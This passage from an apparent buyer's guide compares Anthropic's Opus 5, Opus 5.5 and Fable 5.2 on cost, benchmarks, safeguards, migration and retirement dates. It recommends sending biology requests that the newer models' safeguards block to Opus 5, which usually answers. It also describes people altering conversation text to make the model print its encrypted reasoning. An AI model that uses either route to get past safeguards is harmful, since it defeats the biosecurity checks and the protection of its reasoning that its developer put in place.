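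Customers get the 40% saving at medium effort, but Anthropic ran nearly all of its Opus 5.5 benchmarks at max effort, so a buyer won't get both the saving and the scores above at the same setting. At max, Opus 5.5 cost more than Opus 5 in Artificial Analysis's tests.

New customers now have little reason to choose Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 does better on every test in the table and costs less for every kind of token, and Fable 5.2 is also better and cheaper. Customers who have already built and tested something on Fable 5.1 may still want to keep it for a while.

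Choosing between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is harder. With the worked session's mix of tokens, Fable 5.2 costs 1.75 times as much, so it has to finish 1.75 times as many tasks to match Opus 5.5's cost per success. It finished 1.94 times as many on the Remote Labor Index, but only 1.21 times as many on AutomationBench. Fable 5.2 is therefore likely to be cheaper per success on work that Opus 5.5 usually fails, and Opus 5.5 on work that both can mostly do. If each failure also takes up an hour of someone's time, Fable 5.2 becomes worthwhile at a ratio well below 1.75.

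### Reasons to stay on Opus 5, or to wait

#### Biology and security work

Opus 5.5 is the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's in cybersecurity, biology and the copying of models. Its results on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, help explain why Anthropic tightened them. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Opus 5 scored 33.7% in July and even Mythos 5 scored only 47.0%.

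When the biology safeguards on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 stop a request, Opus 5 usually answers it instead. A lab that works on toxins or viruses may therefore pay for a newer model but get its answers from Opus 5.

The effect on the lab's bill depends on how often this happens. The report summary costs 3 cents on Opus 5 and 2.4 cents on Opus 5.5. If the biology classifier blocks the request on Opus 5.5 before any output, and Anthropic charges for the input as it does on Fable 5, the lab pays 4.6 cents in total: 1.6 cents for the blocked attempt and 3 cents for the answer from Opus 5. Opus 5.5 is therefore cheaper as long as Anthropic blocks fewer than about 27% of the lab's requests. A hospital with everyday clinical questions is probably well under that rate. A toxicology group may be well over it, and would do better to send its biology requests to Opus 5 and everything else to Opus 5.5. The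 group can also apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards.

Security teams should test their own requests on Opus 5.5 before switching. Opus 5 searches source code for vulnerabilities, but Fable 5 often refused to, so a team that relies on these searches can't assume Opus 5.5 will run them. Teams that can get verified have a reason to switch, because the verification program's new access levels start with Opus 5.5.

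#### Short requests with reasoning turned off

Developers can turn reasoning off on Opus 5 at high effort or below, which suits simple, high-volume requests. Reasoning is always on in Opus 5.5, though the model adjusts the amount to each request. Opus 5.5's lower prices save 0.6 cents on the report summary, enough to pay for 300 output tokens. If it uses more than that on reasoning, Opus 5 with reasoning off is cheaper. Low effort should reduce the reasoning, but for work this simple, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 may be a better choice than either Opus model.

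#### Systems that already work

A company may have spent months adjusting its prompts and checks for Opus 5, or may need formal approval to change models. Suppose the move takes an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000 in total. A team that spends $10,000 a month on Opus 5 gets that back in one month if the 40% saving holds. A team that spends $500 a month needs 20 months, and Anthropic may well have withdrawn Opus 5 by then.

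The small team will have to move eventually, but waiting might let it skip a round of migration work. Anthropic released a new Opus model about every two months in 2026, so a team that waits until spring could move straight to whichever is current by then. The risk is that the changes pile up and the team has to make them all at once before a deadline.

### How to move

The code change is small, but some requests that work on Opus 5 return errors on later models. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

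| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning reasoning off | At high effort or below | Not possible | Error |
| Forcing the model to call a tool | Allowed | Error | Error |
| Default effort | High | Medium | High |
| Editing earlier turns but keeping the reasoning that followed | Allowed | Error on newer accounts | Error on all accounts |
| Use without data retention | Allowed | Allowed | Only if Anthropic authorises it |

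A sensible order for the move is:

1. **Change the model name.** On the API, `claude-opus-5` becomes `claude-opus-5-5` or `claude-fable-5-2`. Amazon uses its own versions of these names.
2. **Remove the settings that the new model rejects.** Instead of forcing a tool call, developers can name the tool in the instruction and ask the API to enforce the format of the call.
3. **Set the effort explicitly.** A request that leaves it out drops from high to medium on Opus 5.5, with no warning. That saves money, but it also makes a comparison with Opus 5 unfair.
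4. **Check any code that edits the conversation.** This affects developers who build the message history themselves.
5. **Start new conversations on the new model and let old ones finish on Opus 5**, because the new model can't use the old cache.
6. **Rerun the tests** on real tasks, with the costs and failures counted as described earlier.
7. **Set up a fallback** for requests that the safeguards block.

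Code that previously ran without reasoning also needs its output cap and response parsing checked. Reasoning counts towards the cap, so a low cap can end the response before the model writes any visible text. Reasoning also comes first in the response, so a program that reads only the first block will miss the answer.

#### Editing earlier turns

The API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the developer's program sends back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people were changing the text before a block to get the model to decrypt and print its reasoning, which they could use to train a competing model. The API now checks that everything before the block is unchanged.

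The check also catches legitimate programs that shorten old messages, insert reminders or swap tools partway through. It applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2, but on Opus 5.5 it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so developers with older accounts can move to Opus 5.5 without rewriting anything. Developers can tell the API to discard the affected reasoning and continue, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase output tokens. The lasting fix is to add new material at the end and leave everything before it unchanged, which also preserves the cache. Claude Code and the Claude apps already handle this.

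#### Moving a conversation that is already long

Storing 100,000 tokens of history for the first time on Opus 5.5 costs 50 cents, while Opus 5 could reread its existing copy for 5 cents. Each later call on Opus 5.5 saves about 3 cents on rereading, so the switch takes about 15 more calls to pay for itself, or slightly fewer if you count its cheaper output. Switching is rarely worth it near the end of a job.

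Caching mistakes also cost relatively more on later models. On Opus 5, storing text for five minutes costs 12.5 times as much as rereading it. The ratio is 25 on Opus 5.5 and 50 on Fable 5.2, where losing 100,000 tokens of cached history raises a 2-cent charge to $1. A team whose cache often breaks will save much less than advertised.

#### Fallbacks and limits

API customers have to turn on fallbacks themselves, and they should do so even for office work. Zapier ran AutomationBench on Opus 5.5 without a fallback, so blocked tasks counted as failures, which Anthropic says lowered the score. Fable 5.2 can fall back only to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and neither can read its reasoning, so the first turn after a switch may be slower and more expensive.

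Fable 5.2 also has lower token limits than Opus 5 at each level of API access, so a busy service should check those limits before moving its customers to the newer model.

### How long Opus 5 will be available

Anthropic now labels Opus 5 a legacy model, but it still works. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 24 July 2027 as the earliest date the company could withdraw the model from its own platforms. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. After the withdrawal, every request to the model will fail.

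Recent Opus models have lasted little longer than their guaranteed year. Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.1 exactly a year after releasing it. It will withdraw Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, about 14 months after its release, and gave customers the minimum 60 days' notice. If that pattern holds, Anthropic would withdraw Opus 5 between July and autumn 2027. Opus 5 might last longer because biology requests blocked on the newer models still go to it, and Anthropic would first have to replace it in that role.

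Anthropic emails API customers who are using a model it plans to withdraw. Customers can also export their usage from the developer console, broken down by model and API key, to find forgotten programs that still call Opus 5.

Customers who buy Opus 5 through another company need to check that company's retirement dates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own, and smaller resellers may drop a model much sooner. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gave 30 November 2026 as the last day for Opus 5 on its AI platform, almost eight months before Anthropic's earliest date, and suggested Opus 5.5 as the replacement.
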